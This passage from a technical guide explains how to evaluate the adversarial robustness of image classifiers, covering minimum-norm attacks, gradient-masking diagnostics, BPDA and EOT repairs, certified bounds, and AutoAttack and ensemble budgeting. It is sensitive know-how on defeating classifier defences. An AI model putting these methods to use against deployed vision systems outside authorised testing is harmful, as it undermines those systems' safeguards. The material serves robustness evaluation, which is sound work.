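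### Distances outside the four norms

Projection-based attacks need a fast way to find the nearest point within the radius. For distances where no fast method exists, one alternative is a general constrained solver. Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO, which handles objectives and constraints that are not smooth everywhere. It estimates curvature from earlier gradients, chooses a direction that balances improving the objective against reducing constraint violations, and searches along it for a suitable step.

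That balance fails if the loss can grow without limit, because the solver keeps raising the loss instead of reducing the radius. Liang and colleagues therefore stop counting increases in the loss once the wrong class leads by 0.01 or the cross-entropy reaches 10. The cross-entropy limit is high enough to allow an error on any model with up to about 22,000 classes.

Liang and colleagues tested the solver with ℓ1.5, ℓ8 and LPIPS, the measure of visible difference that ALMA can also minimise. With the margin loss and an LPIPS radius of 0.5, it succeeded on every image in an ImageNet subset, compared with 97.0% for the best of three specialised attacks, though the test covered only one model. The ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 attacks also succeeded every time on that model, but the team did not try to choose realistic radii, so those results show only that the solver can handle such distances.

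The solver can also help with the usual norms. On an ImageNet subset at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.016, the better of two APGD versions reduced robust accuracy to 48.0%. Counting the successes of both APGD and the solver lowered it to 45.2%.

All these experiments use a fixed radius. Liang and colleagues say the solver can also minimise the distance directly, but left those results for later work. An evaluator can bisect on the radius, or use ALMA if the distance has a usable gradient.

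A combined limit may be easier to handle. The set defined by Shirian and colleagues' cap, the ℓ1 radius and the pixel range has a fast exact projection, even though it is not a plain ℓp ball, so they could add the cap to FMN by replacing only the projection. The same approach should work for other limits that have such a projection.

### Where to start

The first choices below are based on the AttackBench rankings and the results above. Extra computation will probably help most in ℓ0, then in ℓ1. When Scionis and colleagues raised the budget of their attack ensembles from 4,000 to 12,000 passes per image, the average optimality score on 13 held-out models rose by about 2.1 points out of 100 in ℓ0, 1.1 in ℓ1, 0.7 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞.

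| Norm | First attack to try | Settings to vary | Sign that more steps are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | Starting point, then initial threshold | The number of changed values still falls near the end of the run |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, then APGD with the joint projection | Loss, starting point, cap on each value | A restart or a capped run finds many errors that the first run missed |
| ℓ2 | DDN | Starting radius, γ, rounding to 256 levels | The radius has crossed the boundary only a few times |
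| ℓ∞ | APGD with bisection, or FMN with sign steps for a small budget | Ratio loss or cross-entropy, target class, initial step | Doubling the steps lowers the median by more than about 1% |
| Other distances | ALMA, or a constrained solver with bisection | Loss and its upper limit, starting point | The solver stops at its time limit while still violating a constraint |

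## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

A large measured distance can mean that the model is robust or that the attack searched badly. To tell which, an evaluator can inspect the run, try other searches that might find a smaller distance, fix whatever blocks the gradient and, for some models, prove a lower bound on the distance.

### Cheap checks on an ordinary run

The first thing to check is the attack's success rate, because it requires no extra computation. A minimum-norm attack has no radius limit, and the valid pixel range contains images of every class, so an adversarial example always exists. Any infinite distance in the results therefore means that the search failed.

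The evaluator can run the same check with a fixed-radius attack by raising the radius. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes the true robust accuracy at this radius is at most 10%. It falls to zero at radius 1.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a defence that fails this check. Its designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an ℓ∞ radius of 2, which is twice the pixel range. Their plots also showed the success rate falling at some larger radii, another sign of a failing attack. An attack built for the defence then made the model assign a chosen wrong class to 92% of the images at radius 0.25 and cut its accuracy to 0%.

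The evaluator should next check whether the attack returns the best point it found or only the last one. Each returned image should be classified again and its perturbation measured. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the projected gradient descent code in CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model. A wrapper that stores the best point, like the one in AttackBench, fixes this without extra passes through the model.

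The margin loss L should fall until the attack first crosses the decision boundary. A minimum-norm attack then moves back and forth across the boundary with L near 0, so the smallest distance found so far is a better measure of progress. If L stays flat before the first success while the radius keeps growing, the gradient is probably not guiding the search, because the lowest L within a ball cannot rise as the ball grows.

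A distance curve that is flat at the end is weak evidence that the attack has found the nearest adversarial example. Under a cosine schedule the last steps are tiny, so the curve flattens even if the attack has missed a nearer one. Two kinds of rerun are more informative: one with twice as many steps, which stretches the whole schedule, and one from a new starting point. The evaluator should compare the distances image by image. If a second run shortens half of them by 10% and lengthens the rest by 10%, the median may hardly move, even though the first run missed a nearer adversarial example on half the images.

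Weaker searches should also do worse than the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. For a minimum-norm attack, these should be slightly smaller than the perturbation it found, so that a single error shows that the attack missed a smaller adversarial perturbation. This takes ten times as many forward passes as a 1,000-step run, so it is practical for only a few images. Finding no errors is only weak evidence that the attack worked, because adversarial directions can be very rare in an image with 3,072 colour values.

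Finally, the evaluator can run the attack on a model known to be weak, such as an undefended copy of the network or one broken on purpose. If the attack also fails on that model, the attack itself is faulty.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned checks of this kind into six automatic tests for gradient-based attacks. They designed the tests for fixed-radius attacks, but most apply to minimum-norm attacks with little change.

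| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code cannot compute it | Replace the faulty part of the model on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average the gradient over noisy copies |
| Silent success | The last point does not fool the model but an earlier one did | Return the best point |
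| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defence, with a loss that covers every part |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no radius limit | Change the loss |

Running the tests in this order saves computation. The evaluator tests for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before the main attack, because either fault would make a full run useless. After the run, the evaluator tests for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these tests has found a problem, the evaluator runs it without a radius limit on about ten images. A minimum-norm attack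 has no radius limit, so running it already covers this last test on every image.

The test for incomplete optimisation uses the last ten steps, which are the whole of a ten-step run, so in such a run it fires whenever the loss has fallen at all. The test for unstable predictions divides by the loss at the original image, so it can fire on a smooth model if that loss is almost 0.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues applied the tests to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table lists the robust accuracy before and after the repairs, and the indicators that fired on the original evaluation.

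| Defence | Indicators that fired | Main repairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, which saturates the output | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | Loss computed from the logits | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | Averaged gradients, best point, more steps | 67% | 9% |
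| Random transformations of the input | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | Averaged gradients, best point, more steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of networks trained to differ | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on how predictions change near the image | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | Normalised gradient, 100 steps instead of 50 | 77% | 1% |
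| JPEG compression of the input, with a misleading output layer | Unavailable gradients, then transfer failure | Substitute gradients, confident misclassification as the goal | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for suspicious inputs | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | More steps, loss that avoids the extra class | 75% | 3% |

No indicator fired on an undefended network, which had 0% robust accuracy under the attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. Two networks are too few to estimate how often the tests give false positives. For six of the seven defences, earlier work had already shown that the original evaluation was wrong, so the experiment mainly shows that the tests detect known faults.

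A stronger standard attack would have corrected some of these figures without any diagnosis. APGD with cross-entropy reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0% and the detector's to 3% because it adjusts its own step size. Diagnosis mattered most for k-winners-take-all, where the gradient itself was faulty. Two versions of APGD left its accuracy at 35% and 28%, while averaging gradients reduced it to 9%.

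Six more published models that resisted attack are harder to judge. With both versions of APGD, the attack without a radius limit failed on two to ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the search gets stuck, but not how many adversarial examples it misses within the usual radius of 8/255. One of the six is network C2 from the FMN experiments. The original claim for it was 62.5% and the best evaluation by 2021 gave 59.5%, a far smaller overestimate than those in the table.

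Triggering none of the six indicators doesn't establish robustness either. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that none remain.

### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient by design:

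- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the model rounds its input.
- Stochastic gradients change from one pass to the next because the model makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the model runs a long loop on the input before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of a failed attack: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradient access beat attacks with it, attacks with no limit on perturbation size fall short of 100% success, random sampling finds errors that the attack missed, or a larger radius does not raise the success rate. Any one of them is a good reason to distrust the result. Their absence is less informative, and Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*,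 object that researchers treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network.

### What masking does to an adaptive radius

An adaptive radius grows after every failure, and if masking caused the failure, a larger radius cannot help.

If masking has shrunk the gradient almost to zero, FMN's first distance estimate is far too large to limit the search. FMN normalises the gradient, so it still takes full-sized steps, but their direction may be little more than rounding error. The attack may eventually cross the boundary, but far from the point nearest the input. If the gradient is exactly zero, the attack has no direction to step in.

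With γ = 0.05, FMN lowers the radius to 0.95 after a success at distance 1. Twenty failures in a row would then raise it to 2.5. FMN keeps the best perturbation it has found, but those twenty steps would have moved the radius away from the minimum adversarial distance.

Randomness in the model can cause the opposite error. Suppose a model misclassifies a slightly altered image on 10% of passes. An attack that tests such points for 100 steps will almost certainly encounter at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%). It then stores that point as a success and searches only for smaller perturbations. The distance it returns may be shorter than the distance to the nearest point that the model usually gets wrong, so it is no longer an upper bound on that distance. The evaluator should define success in advance, such as an error on most of 100 passes, and retest the stored points against that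 definition.

### Repairs and their costs

| Obstacle | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated loss | Margin or ratio loss, computed from the logits | No extra passes |
| Flat region around the original image | Misclassified starting point | 10 forward passes, plus a full run for each start |
| Noisy or random gradient | Average over m copies | m forward and m backward passes per step |
| Part with no useful derivative | Smooth substitute on the backward pass | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, but often more steps |
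| Long loop inside the model | Change of variables that avoids differentiating through the loop | Mostly the evaluator's time |
| No usable gradient anywhere | Attack that uses only the model's decisions | Forward passes only, but many more of them |

A new loss is the easiest thing to try. The next is starting from a misclassified image, so that the search begins at the boundary instead of in the flat region. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, the Brendel–Bethge attack, which always starts this way, found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15 on an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, while the Carlini–Wagner attack found 3.24. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap.

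Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces parts of a model that have no useful derivative with a differentiable substitute on the backward pass. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. The rounded values change in jumps, so the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. BPDA runs the real rounding on the forward pass but computes the gradient on the backward pass as if rounding left the image unchanged. The attack then follows the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes worked much less well or not at all, because the attack was then optimising against a different model.

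Averaging over random copies is called expectation over transformation (EOT). For a random model, the attack averages the gradients of several passes. For a fixed model with a jagged loss, it also adds small random noise to the image before each pass. Averaging m independent copies reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of √m, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many passes. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all used 2,000 copies. With that many copies, a run of 100 steps takes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes per image, 200 times as many as an ordinary FMN run of 1,000 steps. Pintor and colleagues proposed this kind of averaging for robust models such as M4, where noisy gradients may have hindered FMN, but did not test it.

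Attacks that use only the predicted label do not need the model's gradient. Bisection can locate the decision boundary along one direction in ten forward passes. Estimating how the distance to the boundary changes with each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would take about 30,000 passes per gradient estimate, so practical attacks sample a limited number of directions and produce a rougher estimate. They are therefore more useful as a check than as a main measurement. If one finds a smaller distance than the gradient-based attack does, the gradient-based attack needs repair.

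### Adaptive attacks and the claim for FMN

An adaptive norm constraint adjusts one number during the run, by the same rule for every model. An adaptive attack is one that a person has redesigned for a particular defence after studying how that defence works. FMN has an adaptive norm constraint, but it is not an adaptive attack when run with its usual loss.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke or weakened all thirteen defences they studied. Nearly all of the original evaluations had included attacks described as adaptive, but the evaluators had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones that had failed. But no single strategy worked on every defence, and they conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

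Much of Tramèr and colleagues' work went into finding a suitable loss. For example, a classifier may have a detector that rejects an input when its score D is positive. If L is negative when the classifier mislabels the input, an attack succeeds only when L and D are both negative. Minimising L + D can fail even with a perfect optimiser, because L = −5 and D = 1 give a sum of −4 although the detector rejects the input. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. The larger of L and D is consistent, since it is negative exactly when the attack succeeds.

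Pintor and colleagues argue that FMN is easy to adapt to new defences because it combines projected gradient descent, which evaluators already adapt routinely, with a changing radius. This is true for the detector. The larger of L and D can replace L throughout the algorithm, and the first distance estimate still makes sense because this maximum is 0 at the edge of the successful region. BPDA and EOT also work with FMN because they change only how the attack computes its gradient.

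Other adaptations need more work. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes use a loss that matches an image's internal features to those of an image from another class. This loss does not change sign at the decision boundary, so FMN would need a separate test for success and would have to drop its distance estimate, as HO-FMN does. Against a randomised defence, FMN would have to repeat the success test at every step, or it would shrink the radius when the model misclassifies the image by chance.

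The claim is therefore plausible, but the FMN paper does not test it, since the attack was run unchanged on every network. FMN can save the evaluator from rerunning an adapted attack at many radii, but the evaluator must still do the harder work of finding a loss that defeats the defence.

### Proving a lower bound

An image has a certified radius r if there is a proof that no perturbation of size r or less, under a stated norm, changes the model's correct answer. The true minimum distance then lies between r and the distance an attack has found. Over a test set, certified accuracy is the share of images with such a proof at the chosen radius. True robust accuracy at that radius lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

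Exact solvers can supply such proofs, but faster methods compute bounds instead. Interval bound propagation starts with each pixel's possible range and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example y = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. If y were a margin loss, a lower bound above 0 would certify robustness.

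The ranges from interval propagation always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose one hidden neuron outputs h = max(0, δ), the true class scores h + 0.15 and the only other class scores h. The margin is 0.15 for every δ, so no perturbation can cause an error. At radius 0.2, interval propagation puts the true class's score between 0.15 and 0.35 and the other score between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, because the calculation treats the two scores as independent even though both depend on the same h. The proof fails at any radius of 0.15 or more, so a failed proof is not evidence that an adversarial example exists.

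Modern verifiers use tighter bounds and, if those are not enough, split the problem into cases. Training can also make a network easier to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network with a loss that includes its interval bounds, guided by an adversarially trained teacher network of the same design. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in ℓ∞.

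| Network | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for certification | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Trained for certification | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

For the network trained for certification, the gap is 3.3 percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and 0.9 at the larger radius. About 330 in every 10,000 images are therefore undecided at 2/255. For each one, either the attack missed an adversarial example or the verifier failed to prove that none exists.

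For the teachers, the gap is almost as large as the attacked accuracy itself. The figure is about 0% because the verifier spent its limit of 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images without proving any of them robust. The teacher's true robust accuracy at 2/255 may well be higher than the other network's, but the only evidence for this comes from attacks.

A model with a narrower gap can also be less robust. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer design with interval bounds alone and measured 56.10% accuracy under attack and 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255. The gap is 0.1 points, compared with Melis and colleagues' 3.3, but the network's accuracy under attack is 12 points lower, and its accuracy on unaltered images is also lower.

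An ℓ∞ certificate also holds in ℓ2 at the same radius, because no single pixel can change by more than the perturbation's ℓ2 length. The resulting ℓ2 certificate is usually too weak to be useful. A certificate at 8/255 covers an ℓ2 radius of 0.031, while the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates without analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the correct class wins with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value, the certified radius is

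r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Moving the image by a distance s shifts the noise by s/σ standard deviations. In the worst case this lowers the winning probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than r.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates a lower bound from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model labels all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly. Then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified radius of 0.62. If the model labels all of 10,000 copies correctly, the radius rises to 0.80. Ten times as many forward passes therefore increase the radius by only about 30%, even when every label is correct.

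*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. An FMN distance measured on the original network therefore cannot serve as the matching upper bound, so the evaluator has to attack the smoothed classifier, using averaged gradients and testing repeatedly for success. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see, and that the method takes substantial computation.

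### Why the CLEVER score is not a certificate

The CLEVER score also relies on samples, but it estimates a quantity that is much harder to determine. If the gradient of L is never longer than G near the image, a perturbation of length s can lower L by at most G·s, so the distance to the boundary is at least L/G. CLEVER measures the gradient's length at random points around the image, extrapolates from the largest values to estimate G, and divides L by that estimate.

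The score would be a proven lower bound if it used the true G. In the earlier one-pixel example, L starts at 0.5 and its slope has size 1 on one side and 4 on the other. Dividing 0.5 by 4 gives 0.125, a valid lower bound on the true distance of 0.25. If every sample fell where the slope is 1, the score would be 0.5, twice the true distance.

Random samples would soon find the steeper side in one dimension, but in thousands of dimensions a steep region can fill a tiny part of the ball. If it fills one millionth, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 random points all miss it, and extrapolating from those points cannot reveal it. Smoothing avoids this problem because it requires only the share of noisy copies that receive the correct label, which such a small region barely changes.

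The worst case is a model that rounds its input. Its gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so the estimate of G is zero and the CLEVER score suggests unlimited robustness. Gradient-based attacks on the model also fail. Because gradient masking inflates both the CLEVER score and the measured attack distance, a high score cannot confirm that a large distance is accurate.

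## Dividing a query budget among several attacks

Two attacks that look equally strong can fail on different images. Suppose both attack the same four:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Attack B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Smaller distance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

At radius 0.45, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 0%. Each of the smaller distances is still a valid upper bound. Picking the better attack for the whole model would lose most of this improvement.

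The gain depends on how the attacks differ. If B had failed on the same images as A, its queries would have added nothing. An evaluator with limited computation therefore has to decide how much to give each attack. In the figures below, a query is one forward or one backward pass.

### AutoAttack's fixed sequence

AutoAttack divides the query budget the same way for every model. It combines four attacks that the evaluator doesn't have to tune (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*).

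| Order | Attack | Setting | Queries if the image survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | 200 |
| 2 | APGD with the ratio loss, targeted | Nine wrong classes, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | Nine wrong classes, 100 steps each | About 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | One run of 5,000 forward passes | 5,000 |

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that improve the loss.

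AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence at one radius chosen by the evaluator, and each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image that falls to the first attack takes at most 200 queries, while an image that survives all four takes about 9,700. If 51% of the images survive and the rest fall to the first attack, the average should be about 0.51 × 9,700 + 0.49 × 200, or 5,045 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues measured 5,074 on a CIFAR-10 model with that robust accuracy, and 192 on a model with no robust accuracy. AutoAttack therefore uses the most queries on the most robust models, and the evaluator learns how many it needs only by running it.

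Croce and Hein's results show why they wanted four different attacks. The table gives the ℓ∞ robust accuracy under each attack alone and under all four combined, where an image counts as broken if any attack broke it.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
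| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| CIFAR-10, replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the network in the first row, the best single attack did almost as well as all four combined, which broke only one more image in 10,000. On the bilateral network, the combination broke 184 more than the best single attack. FAB broke no images on k-winners-take-all, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Square Attack did well there because it doesn't need the network's faulty gradients.

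Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of 49 models without random components, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. Croce and Hein nevertheless recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

### How RobustBench uses it

*RobustBench* relies on AutoAttack for its public rankings. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop before classifying, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably. It also lists a lower robust accuracy if anyone finds one with another attack.

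A warning appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient-based attacks, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The team added the warning after the k-winners-take-all result. Running Square Attack thirty times instead of once lowered that model's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%, so the full sequence of attacks had overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 11.1 points.

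For ordinary adversarially trained models, much less computation can be enough. A side experiment on fairness between classes used only APGD with the ratio loss, with three target classes and 20 steps each, or about 120 queries per image. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than half a percentage point on average. AutoAttack's remaining queries are mostly a safeguard against unusual models.

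### Choosing runs by their gain per query

Croce and Hein chose the attacks in AutoAttack by hand. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for the whole robustness curve. According to them, Liu, Peng and Tang's method also selects attacks greedily, but for a single radius.

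The pool contains FMN, PDPGD, σ-zero, ALMA, DDN, APGDmin (APGD with an adaptive radius) and PDGD, a relative of PDPGD for ℓ2. Each attack runs only in the norms it supports. APGDmin appears twice, once with cross-entropy and once with the ratio loss. Every attack has one untargeted run and nine targeted runs, and all except ALMA and DDN also have five restarts from random points. Each run can use at most 1,000 queries, or 500 steps.

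The aim is to maximise the ensemble's optimality score, averaged over a set of training models. The score compares the ensemble's curve with the curve obtained by running the entire pool at full length. Trying every possible division of the queries would take far too long, so Scionis and colleagues use a greedy rule:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider raising any one run to any higher level, in steps of 100 queries.
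3. Divide each resulting gain in the average score by the number of added queries.
4. Make the purchase with the largest ratio.
5. Repeat until the budget is used up or no affordable purchase improves the score.

A restart can be added to the ensemble only if the attack's ordinary run is already in it. A run aimed at one wrong class cannot have more queries than the run aimed at the next more likely wrong class.

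### The greedy rule on four images

In this example, one model classifies four images correctly, there are three possible runs, and the budget is 400 queries. A dash means the run found no adversarial example.

| Run | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 queries | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – | 0.70 |
| A, 200 queries | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – | 0.70 |
| B, 100 queries | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | – | 0.65 |
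| B, 200 queries | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.70 |
| C, 100 queries | – | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| C, 200 queries | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The pool's best distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The best possible total reduction from the largest of these is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.0. Run A achieves a reduction of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so its score is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.70.

The next table shows the gain per 100 added queries at each round.

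| Purchase | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to 100 | 0.70 (chosen) | – | – | – |
| A to 200 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to 100 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to 200 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Too expensive |
| C to 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 (chosen) | – | – |
| C to 200 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.05 (chosen) | – |

The final ensemble runs A for 100 queries and C for 200, and scores 0.95. It leaves out B, although B scored 0.65 alone and C only 0.25, because A already succeeds on the images where B does. The last 100 queries go unused because the only addition that would still help needs 200.

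A greedy rule can also give a poor division. Suppose 200 queries are left, and one option adds 0.10 to the score for 100 queries while another adds 0.18 for 200. The rule selects the first because it adds more per 100 queries (0.10 against 0.09). If nothing else improves the score with the remaining 100 queries, the ensemble gains 0.10 instead of 0.18. Such leftovers matter less with a budget of thousands of queries, but Scionis and colleagues claim only to approximate the best division.

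### Training models, held-out models and nested budgets

Scionis and colleagues collected 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images on each. They used 17 models to build the ensembles and held out the other 13 for testing. Average scores on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 points out of 100, so the allocations do not depend on peculiarities of the training models. The test is somewhat lenient, though, because nine of the 13 held-out models come from a research team or model library that also supplied a training model.

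Scionis and colleagues saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The greedy rule only adds queries, so each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones. An evaluator can therefore start with 4,000 queries, look at the result and resume the same runs later.

To make this possible, every run follows its 500-step schedule from the start. An allocation of 100 queries therefore covers only the first 50 steps of that schedule. During those steps, FMN with its usual settings still changes its radius by almost 5% per step. A separate run with a 50-step schedule could find a smaller distance, but it could not be resumed.

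### How much of the budget goes to FMN

| Norm | Largest shares of the 12,000 queries | FMN's queries at 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 71%, PDPGD 27% | 200 / 200 / 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 75%, PDPGD 22.5% | 300 / 300 / 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 51%, ALMA 25%, APGDmin 24% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 62.5%, PDPGD 29% | 800 / 1,000 / 1,000 |

FMN contributes most in ℓ∞. At 4,000 queries, its ordinary run is the largest single run in the ensemble and uses a fifth of the budget. But it soon reaches its cap, and the rule then ranks restarts of APGDmin and PDPGD above any restart of FMN. In ℓ0 and ℓ1, a few short FMN runs are worth the few queries they use. At 12,000 queries, FMN's share of the budget is 2.5% in each of these two norms, 8.3% in ℓ∞ and zero in ℓ2.

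An attack that is strong alone can still get a share of zero if, like run B in the example, it adds little to the others. DDN also gets no queries in ℓ2, although it had the highest ℓ2 scores in AttackBench. FMN's main idea remains in the ensembles, since APGDmin adjusts its radius in much the same way.

The shares also apply only to the versions tested. Scionis and colleagues ran FMN with default settings, from the original image or a random point near it. They did not test starting from misclassified images, as Pintor and colleagues did, or the tuned variants of Mura and colleagues. On current evidence, an evaluator with several thousand queries per image should include FMN in ℓ∞ but not spend the whole budget on it in any norm.

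### The ensembles against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack over whole curves, using AutoAttack's results at ten radii per model. They also compared them at the standard radius alone, the setting AutoAttack was built for. The table shows how many of the 13 held-out models the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 | Standard radius, 4,000 | Standard radius, 12,000 |
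|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The case for the ensembles is clearest in ℓ2. With 12,000 queries, they lowered robust accuracy at the standard radius by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack with 2,204 queries per image, compared with 16.8% under the ensembles with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

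In ℓ∞ at the standard radius, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average, or two images in 1,000. The ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack in five cases, but four of those were ties. AutoAttack's largest lead was on an ImageNet model, where it reduced robust accuracy to 32.2% with only 3,244 queries, while the ensemble reached 33.1% after 12,000. An evaluator who needs one ℓ∞ figure at the standard radius has no reason to replace AutoAttack.

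For ℓ1, whether AutoAttack or an ensemble finds more errors depends on the query budget. AutoAttack used between 219 and 3,682 queries on the held-out models, always fewer than the smallest ensemble, and usually found more errors than that ensemble at the standard radius. The ensembles found more errors than AutoAttack only with two or three times as many queries, and at 12,000 queries they led by 0.6 points on average.

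These query counts are for a single radius, however. If the radii for AutoAttack's curve are spread evenly over the distances, about half the images survive on average, and the curve takes roughly 50,000 queries per image. The ensembles need at most 12,000 to produce theirs.

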